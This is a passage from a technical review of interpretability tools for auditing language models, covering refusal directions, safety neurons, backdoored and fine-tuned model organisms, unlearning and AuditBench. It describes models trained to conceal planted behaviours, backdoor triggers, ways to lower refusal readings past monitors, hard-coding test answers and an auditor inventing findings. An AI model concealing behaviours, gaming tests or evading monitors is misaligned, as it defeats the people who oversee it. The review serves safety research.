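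Chance accounts for some of the 10.3%. With thousands of communities and many subsets of layers to try, some combinations will pass by luck. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues randomly swapped neurons between communities within each layer, keeping every community the same size. In a smaller run with a million prompts, the shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts and the original ones 9.9%. The original communities did clearly better than chance, but a single pass on a single layer isn't enough for an auditor to conclude that a community is real.

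The same run also built communities from the most active neurons, without using the derivative. These explained only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled communities. This suggests that neurons that are active together often have no joint effect on the next token. It does not refute Shafran, Geiger and Geva, whose method weighs whole patterns of activation and who tested their groups by steering.

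A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by what they do:

| Behaviour | Share of the explained prompts | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Completing stock phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Holding down a particular word | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Layout, code and punctuation | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Completing split words | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Vocabulary of one subject | 3.0% | 9.0% |
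| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Anything else | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Most of these behaviours are simple. One community of six neurons promotes "each" only when "each other" is about to follow. Another, with two neurons in layer 29, suppresses "fraction" and related words. Removing it after "we could conceivably give" raised the probability of "fractions" from 21% to 74%. Few communities handle grammar, but those that do are useful on many prompts.

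The retrieval and computation communities are closest to what an auditor would want to follow. One of them, a group of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21, supports multiplication, division and unit conversion. But together these communities explain fewer than 0.2% of the held-out prompts. The labels are also approximate, and the researchers warn that they may be inaccurate or too broad.

### Rare behaviours in a search for common ones

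The search can miss rare behaviours because it relies on repetition. The method links two neurons only if it has picked them together for at least five prompts, so it misses any behaviour that appears on fewer than five of the ten million. It may also miss a behaviour that appears on ten. If two neurons are each picked on 1% of other prompts, they will be picked together on about 1,000 prompts by chance, give or take 32, and the correction for popular neurons would treat ten more as noise. The search can therefore find a rare behaviour only if the method seldom picks its neurons for other prompts.

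Rare behaviours may also be less concentrated in small groups of neurons. Shilov and colleagues speculate that a model develops a small dedicated group for a behaviour it must perform often and exactly right, such as using correct grammar or closing brackets. If so, rare behaviours would be spread over more neurons. A behaviour that developers or attackers add by fine-tuning could be an exception, because it may be rare in use but was common during fine-tuning.

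The search also covers only the last token of each prompt. Suppose a model behaves badly whenever a certain phrase appears in its instructions. Some neurons would detect the phrase where it appears, attention would carry that information to later tokens, and other neurons would produce the bad answer there. The method could find the neurons that produce the answer but not those that detect the phrase, although an auditor could learn from the detecting neurons what triggers the behaviour.

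At each value of γ, a neuron belongs to only one community. This is a problem for neurons like the core weekday neurons in GPT-2 Large, which belong with all seven days. Pooling the results for six values of γ allows some overlap, but a neuron with a common function and a rare one will probably end up with neurons that share the common function. The community's label would then leave out the rare function, which may be the important one for an auditor.

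An auditor can improve the odds by choosing the prompts. Shilov and colleagues did this on a small scale by adding texts aimed at behaviours they expected to depend on few neurons. An auditor could also add conversations about weapons, requests to deceive, or the unusual inputs that testingthewaters recommends. This takes less knowledge than training a probe, because the auditor needs suitable prompts but no labels. But some of those prompts still have to set off the behaviour, and if the behaviour has a hidden trigger, the auditor may not know what to write.

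## How language models represent refusal of harmful requests

Refusal is easier to study than a behaviour with an unknown trigger, because an auditor can write harmful requests and see which ones the model declines. Researchers have described refusal using both directions and neurons. In 2024 Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that, in many chat models, changing the activations along a single direction in the residual stream changes whether the model refuses (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*).

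### Cones of refusal directions

The usual estimate of a refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, instead trained directions so that adding more of one would make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it would change the responses to harmful requests but not to harmless ones. They found many such directions, arranged in cones, in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

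A cone starts from N perpendicular directions of length 1, called b₁ to b_N here. It contains every direction

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With two directions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between them. It contains 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ but not 0.6b₁ − 0.8b₂, which would push against refusal along b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. A five-dimensional cone covers only 1/32 of the directions in its space, and the more dimensions a cone had, the more of the directions sampled from it had only a weak effect.

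A cone of refusal directions does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose a model refuses when the reading along a single direction u is above 0.6, and u lies halfway between b₁ and b₂, so that u = 0.71b₁ + 0.71b₂. If the activations on a harmful request equal u, the reading is 1. Removing the b₁ part leaves 0.71b₂, whose reading along u is 0.5, too low for a refusal. Removing the b₂ part instead has the same effect, so b₁ and b₂ both appear to be refusal directions, although the model uses only u.

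Perpendicular directions can also affect each other, because a neuron in a later layer may read one and write along the other. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this when they ablated one of two perpendicular refusal directions and the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore introduced a stricter condition. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is the reading divided by the lengths of both vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.)

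They found several refusal directions that came close to meeting this condition, though the later ones had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, several directions together had a larger effect than one alone, which suggests that they capture different parts of the mechanism. But the condition only concerns how strongly each direction is present in the activations, so later layers could still add independent directions into a single sum, as the model in the example does with b₁ and b₂.

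### Different reasons for refusing

Models also refuse requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, which the researchers take as evidence that the directions are distinct.

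This range is hard to interpret because the directions for most categories were computed by subtracting an average taken from the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for two kinds of refused prompt and the average for harmless prompts were perpendicular to each other and equally long, the two directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. A value near 0.5 could therefore come from the subtraction alone.

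When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety, so that direction does not account for every refusal. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that, at every layer, activations for refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety were less similar to each other than activations for the matching control prompts were to each other.

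Yet steering Gemma 2 9B along any of the 11 directions made it refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. The direction affected how the model worded its refusal, for example as a moral judgement, a legal warning or an expression of confusion. The refusal rates were similar partly because the steering was strong enough to make the model refuse almost everything. But the categories also shared a core set of SAE entries, while many other entries were specific to one or a few categories. This fits the idea that different reasons for refusing feed into a partly shared mechanism.

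### Neurons that change with safety training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, started from neurons. They took chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B and trained them further to prefer harmless answers. This training only rescaled the activations of MLP neurons, so each neuron kept its read and write vectors and the researchers could compare it with itself. They ran both versions of a model on the same responses and gave every neuron a score:

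change score = √(average of (activation before training − activation after training)²)

A neuron whose activation differs by 3 on one token in four and is otherwise the same scores √(9/4), or 1.5.

They then let the version without safety training write responses. At each token, they replaced the activations of the highest-scoring neurons with those of the safety-trained version. A separate model scored how harmful the responses were, with lower scores for safer ones. In Llama 2, patching 20,000 neurons lowered the score on the BeaverTails test from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly below the safety-trained model's −11.8. The patch therefore recovered 9.6/9.4, or 102%, of the gain from safety training. The same calculation for the other models, and for a second test called HarmBench, gives:

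| Model | Share of neurons patched | Gain recovered on BeaverTails | Gain recovered on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.7% | 102% | 81% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.4% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemma 7B | 2.9% | 81% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues report that patching recovers over 90% of the safety-trained model's performance, and a revised version of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* gives the same figure for patching about 5% of neurons. In the table, patching sometimes recovers a smaller share of the improvement from safety training. Still, patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect, and five training runs with different random seeds produced nearly the same list of neurons.

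The experiment could not have shown a role for attention, because the safety training changed only MLP activations. Patching every MLP neuron was therefore certain to restore the whole effect. In the experiment, patching about 5% of them restored most of it. These neurons are also hard to recognise from the tokens they promote. For the top neurons, those tokens include food terms, conjunctions and closing brackets, and none relate to safety.

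The number of safety neurons found depends on the method. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, put them at less than 1% of the total, and *Who Transfers Safety?* describes a small set that works across languages. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) applies a stricter test to ten models that process images as well as text. A probe first selects candidates, and a candidate counts only if setting it to an average value reduces the likelihood of refusal by more than the same change to 300 control neurons would explain. The search then runs again to find backup neurons.

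### Neurons shared with helpfulness

Chen and colleagues repeated their search after training models to be more helpful. About 15,000 neurons were on both the safety and helpfulness lists. In Llama 2, two random lists of 20,000 neurons would share about 1,100. The safety list overlapped much less with the lists for reasoning and for extracting information.

The two kinds of training gave the shared neurons different activations. When the researchers copied only these neurons' activations from the helpful version of Llama 2 into the safe version, the safe version's helpfulness score rose by 9.3 points, but its harm score also rose, by 9.7. Copying the safe version's activations into the helpful version lowered the harm score by 12.9 points and the helpfulness score by 3.5. The other two models showed the same pattern.

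The researchers use this to explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that often comes with safety training. A simpler explanation for part of the overlap may be that refusing a request is usually unhelpful, so both kinds of training have to change how readily the model refuses, in opposite directions. In either case, an auditor cannot tell from a change in these neurons whether the model has become less safe or just more willing to answer ordinary questions.

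### From many neurons to one direction

If r is a refusal direction of length 1, an MLP layer's contribution to the reading along r is a sum over its neurons:

r · output = a₁(r · v₁) + a₂(r · v₂) + … + aₙ(r · vₙ)

A direction could summarise a long list of neurons, because thousands of small contributions from neurons can add up to a large projection onto that direction. But the sum doesn't show which contributions cancel out, and it leaves out those from attention.

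In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) measured how much each attention and MLP layer contributes to the refusal direction in four models. Attention layers made the largest individual contributions, while MLP layers made smaller contributions that were more spread out. Two MLP layers in Qwen3 4B contributed negatively to the direction.

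Siu and colleagues also report that about half of the residual stream's coordinates carry most of the direction's effect, and conclude that the direction partly lines up with the coordinates. This evidence is weak. They chose the smallest set of coordinates that accounts for 95% of the direction's squared length. This set contained 51–54% of the coordinates, compared with about 55% for a random direction.

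*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons and directions in the same model, QwQ-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers and sometimes writes that a prompt looks like a test. The researchers looked for neurons whose activations differ between these remarks and the rest of the reasoning, then fixed each one at its average value outside the remarks. Fixing 5,000 neurons almost eliminated the remarks.

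Refusals also became rarer, even on questions where the model made no such remark with or without the intervention. On those questions, fixing 30,000 neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing random neurons lowered it to 54.5%. The researchers had not selected the neurons for refusal, and only 3 of the 147 sentences they used to find them contained explicit refusal wording, but one of the neurons promotes words such as "refuse" and "avoid".

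Feng and colleagues tested how much of this effect runs along the refusal direction, r. Fixing the neurons changes a layer's output, and they removed the part of that change along r. With r = (1, 0), for example, a change of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), so the layer's output along r stays as it was. This correction undid 48–57% of the drop in refusals, while remarks about tests stayed rare. The missing remarks explained 4–10% of the drop, and other internal changes explained the remaining 39–47%.

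The direction captured about half of these neurons' effect on refusal. The rest of the effect may come from other refusal directions, or from a weaker internal signal that the prompt is a test. The proportion could differ for Chen and colleagues' safety neurons, which were selected by a different method in different models.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A direction computed from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones mixes harm with refusal, since the two usually occur together. Suppose the activations have one coordinate for harm and one for refusal. The average is then (1, 1) for the refused harmful requests and (0, 0) for the answered harmless ones, and the difference gives the direction (1, 1). A harmful request that the model answers, (1, 0), and a harmless one that it refuses, (0, 1), both have a dot product of 1 with this direction, so an auditor can't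 use it to tell them apart.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined harmful and harmless requests, including both refused and answered examples of each. At the last token of the user's request, activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last token of the full prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn, activations grouped by whether the model refused.

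The researchers also tested the two directions by steering the model on harmless requests. To each request they added the question of whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering along the refusal direction generally did not.

The first result is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is less clear. In the comments on the researchers' post, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the direction may simply promote words of refusal, which can include "No". If so, the answer would stay "No" whether or not the model's judgement of the request had changed.

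According to *HARC* (2026), the two directions are closely coupled in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and furthest apart in the late layers, with a similar structure in five model families. The choice of layer and token therefore affects what an auditor measures.

Chen and colleagues' neuron lists do not distinguish how a model recognises harm from how it responds, because safety training can change both. Some neurons could still follow only one of the two, and an auditor could look for them by running the four-way test for mixed selectivity with harm and refusal as the two properties.

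### Monitoring refusal from the inside

A monitor that reads one direction can miss a change in another. Suppose a model refuses when its readings along two independent directions add up to more than 2, and each is normally 1.5 on a harmful request. If a prompt lowers the second reading to 0, the model complies, but the first reading stays at 1.5. This is realistic because Wollschläger and colleagues showed that specially designed text can lower the reading along one of their independent directions.

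A monitor that reads harm and refusal separately would be able to flag a request that the model is about to answer but probably shouldn't, because the harm reading would be high and the refusal reading low. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector from the harm signal alone. It correctly identified 75% of harmful prompts that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safeguards, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. The signal also remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning that made models accept harmful requests. But the harmfulness direction varies between categories of risk, so a detector built on familiar categories may miss others. It may also miss a planted behaviour that doesn't involve a harmful-looking request.

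Auditors can also use neurons to monitor a model for harmful responses. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of 1,500 safety neurons at the end of the prompt. Before the model had written anything, the classifier predicted whether the response would be harmful, with an average accuracy of 79.4% on test sets it had not trained on. The classifier is a linear probe, so it is also a direction, with 1,500 nonzero weights. An auditor can trace an alarm back to particular neurons, but many of them probably also affect helpfulness, and their descriptions may be unrelated to safety.

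Feng and colleagues' correction suggests a way to check whether a direction is still the right one to monitor. An auditor could measure what share of a neuron set's effect on refusal runs along that direction, then repeat the measurement after each round of training. If the share falls while the model refuses as often as before, refusal has moved to a route that the monitor doesn't measure.

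## Finding planted behaviours in fine-tuned models

When an auditor searches an ordinary model for an unknown behaviour, nobody can tell what the audit missed. Researchers therefore practise on model organisms, which are models they train to have a known unwanted behaviour. In an auditing game, an auditor who hasn't seen the training has to identify the behaviour.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit errors in a reward model, which scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Three of the four human teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The teams used SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed. People also can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

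Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for an AI agent to audit. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Half of the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from 40,000 invented documents that describe it. Many models revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained half of each set to imitate evasive answers, and the other half with KTO, a method that also penalises answers that reveal the behaviour. The models trained with KTO were harder to catch.

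### What fine-tuning changes

An auditor who also has the model from before fine-tuning can compare the two versions and ignore everything they share. If a weight matrix was W and is now W′, the change can be split into terms, ordered by strength:

W′ − W = s₁p₁q₁ᵀ + s₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along a direction q, multiplies it by s, and outputs the result along a direction p. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that projecting the change onto its strongest direction isolates planted behaviours. *Watch the Weights* (2025) also provides a way to find, without the training data, what fine-tuning added. This kind of method is well suited to backdoors, behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger, because the weights have changed whether or not any of the auditor's prompts contains the trigger.

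The way researchers build model organisms may explain part of this concentration. Many use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small patch to add to them. Sheshadri and colleagues used patches of rank 64, which have at most 64 terms in the sum above, while an unrestricted change to a large matrix could have thousands.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow topic biases a model's activations so strongly that simple tools can reveal the topic. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this bias may make their models easier to audit than models whose unwanted behaviour emerged more diffusely. Success rates on model organisms may therefore overstate how well audits would work on those other models, whichever unit the auditor uses.

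### Comparing each neuron with itself

The strongest direction in a weight change has no description, so an auditor has to steer the model along it to see what it does. Neurons can already have descriptions from before the fine-tuning. *AutoDiff* (Woo) compares two models by profiling every MLP neuron in both and selecting those that differ most.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap also compare each neuron before and after fine-tuning. They study models with backdoors and two other kinds of model organism. In emergent misalignment, training on bad advice about a narrow topic makes a model malicious on unrelated topics. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's text that never mentions the trait. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. If so, an auditor can use descriptions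 of the neurons from before fine-tuning to understand a new behaviour. For example, a planted habit of discussing food in a certain year could rely on existing neurons for food and dates.

The Chinese press report 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) gives the results of their blind audit. Shone and Dunlap collected 68 LoRA patches, 63 of them from public sources. Of these, 58 planted a behaviour, such as believing a false fact, exploiting a reward or hinting at a secret word without ever revealing it. The other ten were clean. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools:

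| What the auditor could use | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the main direction of the fine-tuning change | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

One model talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs. The auditor with neuron readings still identified it in all three attempts.

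In the audit, neuron readings raised the success rate by 14 points when the auditor already had the direction. This doesn't show that neuron readings work better than a direction. Both probably reveal some of the same behaviours, so if the auditor had received the neurons first, the neurons might have added more and the direction less.

The percentages also cover only models with planted behaviours, so an auditor that always reports a problem could score well and still be useless on clean models. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an AI auditor for concerning findings, and it learned to make up alarming ones. They kept false alarms rare by comparing pairs of investigations and by planting nothing in half of the training cases.

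Neurons also worked as ready-made detectors and steering vectors. Shone and Dunlap chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that most activate each neuron, its automated description and the tokens it promotes. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained probe is therefore usually the better detector for an auditor who has labels. The neurons' write vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

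### Knowledge hidden by unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by training it further, which they call unlearning. The result can resemble a planted behaviour, because the model may still have the knowledge but have learned to fail at certain questions. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 models after unlearning, using 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

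On the usual test, in which the model picks A, B, C or D, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the answers. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. A model can therefore still favour the correct answer when it picks the wrong letter.

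In several models, the researchers returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. This is causal evidence that the neurons affect those answers, but it does not show that they store the knowledge. They may only have been blocking it.

Shone and Dunlap describe two main mechanisms that hide the models' knowledge. The methods that lowered scores most successfully seem to work like a backdoor, with text about cybersecurity as the trigger that disrupts the model's computation. Four other methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) seem to let the model compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it near the output. They suppress it by raising the activations of neurons that are active on all text, typically by a factor of 3 to 50 and by several hundred under TAR.

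Removing a shift along a direction can also undo some of the hiding. In models trained with two methods called K-FADE and CUT, questions about cybersecurity shift the activations along a common direction. With only this shift removed, the correct answer ranked first on 72–84% of the questions, up from 32–47%. The comparison of neurons helped to explain how each method suppressed the answers.

Tests from outside the model also suggest that much of the knowledge remains after unlearning. 凤凰网 also describes a 2024 experiment in which Deeb and Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on other supposedly forgotten facts, which could not be inferred from the first ones, recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that changing the questions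 and using strategic prompts exposed information that standard tests had suggested was gone.

### Learned directions for a misaligned persona

Researchers have studied emergent misalignment mostly with learned directions. In an example from OpenAI, GPT-4o suggested freelancing and selling valuables when asked for ways to raise money. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

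*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2026) used an SAE to compare models before and after such training. It found several entries for "misaligned personas". An entry for a toxic persona controlled the misalignment most strongly, and its activation predicted whether a model would be misaligned. This is good evidence for a learned direction, because the researchers had not specified the persona in advance and the entry passed both a causal and a predictive test. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored the model's normal behaviour.

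The search covered only the entries whose activations had increased most, so it would have missed an entry that normally kept the model helpful and had become weaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that such entries exist.

Ranking entries by how much they changed can also mislead an auditor, because an entry may change a lot without affecting the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe the earlier work as a two-step search that first selects the entries that differ most. They propose attribution, which estimates how much each entry contributes to a misaligned answer.

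Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. They name a trait, such as "evil" or sycophancy, and compute its direction as the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't, as others did for refusal. Fine-tuning that makes a model more evil also shifts its activations along the "evil" vector. The vectors are therefore useful for monitoring a known trait, but an auditor has to think of the trait first.

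Emergent misalignment is also easier to detect than a backdoor, because it appears on many ordinary prompts, while a backdoor may never appear unless the auditor finds the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to its trigger, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028". They learned steering vectors that produced the action without the trigger, then looked for SAE entries that resembled those vectors. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

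### A probe direction that did not switch off backdoors

More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed their refusal direction. Most come from individuals, and a user can't easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether steering could switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters.

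Harabor and colleagues started from earlier work, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, in which a simple probe could detect when a model with a backdoor was about to behave dangerously. They built a direction from the six questions used in that work and steered the models along it, but this worked no better than steering along random directions. They found no single steering intervention that switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

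The random directions matter because a strong push in any direction can damage a model enough to stop its backdoor behaviour. If a random direction and the probe direction each stopped the backdoor on 30% of prompts, the result would not show that the probe direction has any particular connection to the backdoor. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can fail to detect this damage, because a steered model may still pick the right letter when its written answers have become much worse.

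A direction built from the trigger worked better, but an ordinary user doesn't know the trigger. A direction can detect a backdoor without controlling it. Suppose the trigger adds (1, 1) to the activations, where the first coordinate represents danger and the second produces the bad output. A probe for danger finds the direction (1, 0), and its reading rises from 0 to 1 when the trigger is present. Removing that direction leaves (0, 1), so the model still produces the bad output. The difference in activations between prompts with and without the trigger is (1, 1), and subtracting it removes both parts.

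The result is therefore evidence against using the probe direction to turn the behaviour on or off, but not against using it for detection. Detection alone may give the auditor little information about what was planted. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of methods on a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag the altered models, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was.

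### Turning activations into text

Neurons and directions both require the auditor to interpret a list of active units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this step by translating a whole activation vector into a few paragraphs of text. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of a token and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to produce the original vector. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small error

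‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstructed vector. The two parts first learn from summaries that another model wrote of the text leading up to each activation. After this stage they capture 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training 60–80%.

The method has been useful on a real model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian during pre-release tests. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

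To test a description causally, the researchers edit it and turn both versions back into vectors. In one example, Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, edited related words to match, and steered the model along the difference between the two reconstructed vectors. The new rhyme appeared about half the time. So even this method relies on a direction to test cause and effect, although it specifies no basic unit.

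Descriptions can also be false. The researchers found that they often get the general theme right but invent details, such as naming a particular king when the text is about his dynasty. Good reconstruction doesn't prevent this, because the reconstructor can learn to decode a false description. If the verbalizer always wrote "a recipe" for legal contracts, the reconstructor could learn to turn "a recipe" into the activations for a contract.

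*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B whose training started with entirely implausible summaries. It reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The readable text therefore depends heavily on the summaries used at the start. An auditor should treat a description as a hypothesis and check it by another method, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did in their case studies.

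They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating the model from Marks and colleagues' auditing game. These agents found the cause of the model's misalignment more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without its training data. Noqta, a technology news site, puts their success rate at 12–15%, compared with under 3% for the alternatives, so most of their audits still failed.

Anthropic now puts more weight on tools of this kind. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that the team had moved away from trying to understand a network completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Lindsey describes translating activations into text as tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors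 based on such tools, but the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Which tools helped in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools on their 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. This rule is generous because a real auditor would still have to find out which guess was correct.

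| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts that the model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the auditor supplies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations by Petri, another AI auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another AI model to write many varied prompts, and none of them looked inside the model being audited. When the auditor had to write its own prompts, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat.

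Tools that use activations helped only on the easier models. On those that had learned from documents and from imitating evasive answers, the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, these tools made the auditor slightly less successful. Steering towards honesty did harm because the steered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the auditor then investigated.

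SAEs gave little benefit on average, but they helped with one model, which was trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts without SAEs and in 8 of 16 with them. The active entries concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the auditor topics to ask about. However, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on the same model with each of two tools that generate many prompts.

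In another case, the planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into the code. SAE entries pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The auditor saw these entries but asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool reveals relevant evidence but the agent fails to use it.

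The SAE test also used only 50 general prompts and activations from one layer, so it was unlikely to capture a behaviour that needs a particular context. The SAEs were made for the original Llama 3.3 70B and may have had no feature that represented well something that fine-tuning added. The low average therefore shows that this way of using SAEs didn't help much, but not that learned directions can't find planted behaviours. AuditBench didn't test neuron readings, and Shone and Dunlap used a stronger auditor on different models, so their 75% can't be compared with these figures.

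### The units on the five tests

For planted behaviours, neurons do best at surviving further training, because the method compares each neuron before and after that training. They also take little effort to use if the auditor has the original model. Their descriptions remain useful if fine-tuning mostly reuses existing functions. The causal evidence is strongest for unlearning, where restoring neurons changed the model's answers. In the blind audit, the neurons helped the auditor guess the behaviour, but this doesn't prove that they produced it. Coverage is also incomplete, because when fine-tuning changes attention layers, MLP neurons show only the effects of those changes.

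Directions get mixed results because researchers find them in different ways. The main direction of a weight change takes little computation to find and needs no labels, but it may leave out a second, weaker behaviour and has to be recomputed after each round of training. SAE entries are easier to read, and there is good causal evidence for the toxic persona entry, but training a dictionary takes a lot of computation, and the dictionary can lack the entry an auditor needs. Probe directions are easy to compute once labels exist, but they failed the causal test in Harabor and colleagues' experiment.

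Natural language autoencoders are the easiest to read but among the most compute-intensive. An autoencoder's two parts both need training, and together they are about 1.7 times as large as the model if the chosen layer is two thirds of the way through it. These autoencoders leave 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and a planted behaviour could be in that part. An auditor would also have to check whether an autoencoder still works after fine-tuning changes the model's activations.

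None of these studies gave an auditor neuron groups found by factorisation or by a search for communities. The nearest test was restoring a few dozen neurons in the unlearned models, but those were neurons that had changed, not a group that an auditor had identified beforehand. Small groups are worth testing because Microsoft researchers reportedly planted a backdoor by modifying only a handful of dormant neurons (TechRadar, *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*).

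None of these studies compares single neurons, neuron groups and directions on the same models. Shone and Dunlap's blind audit comes closest, but it did not test neuron groups, and no auditor used neurons without the direction.
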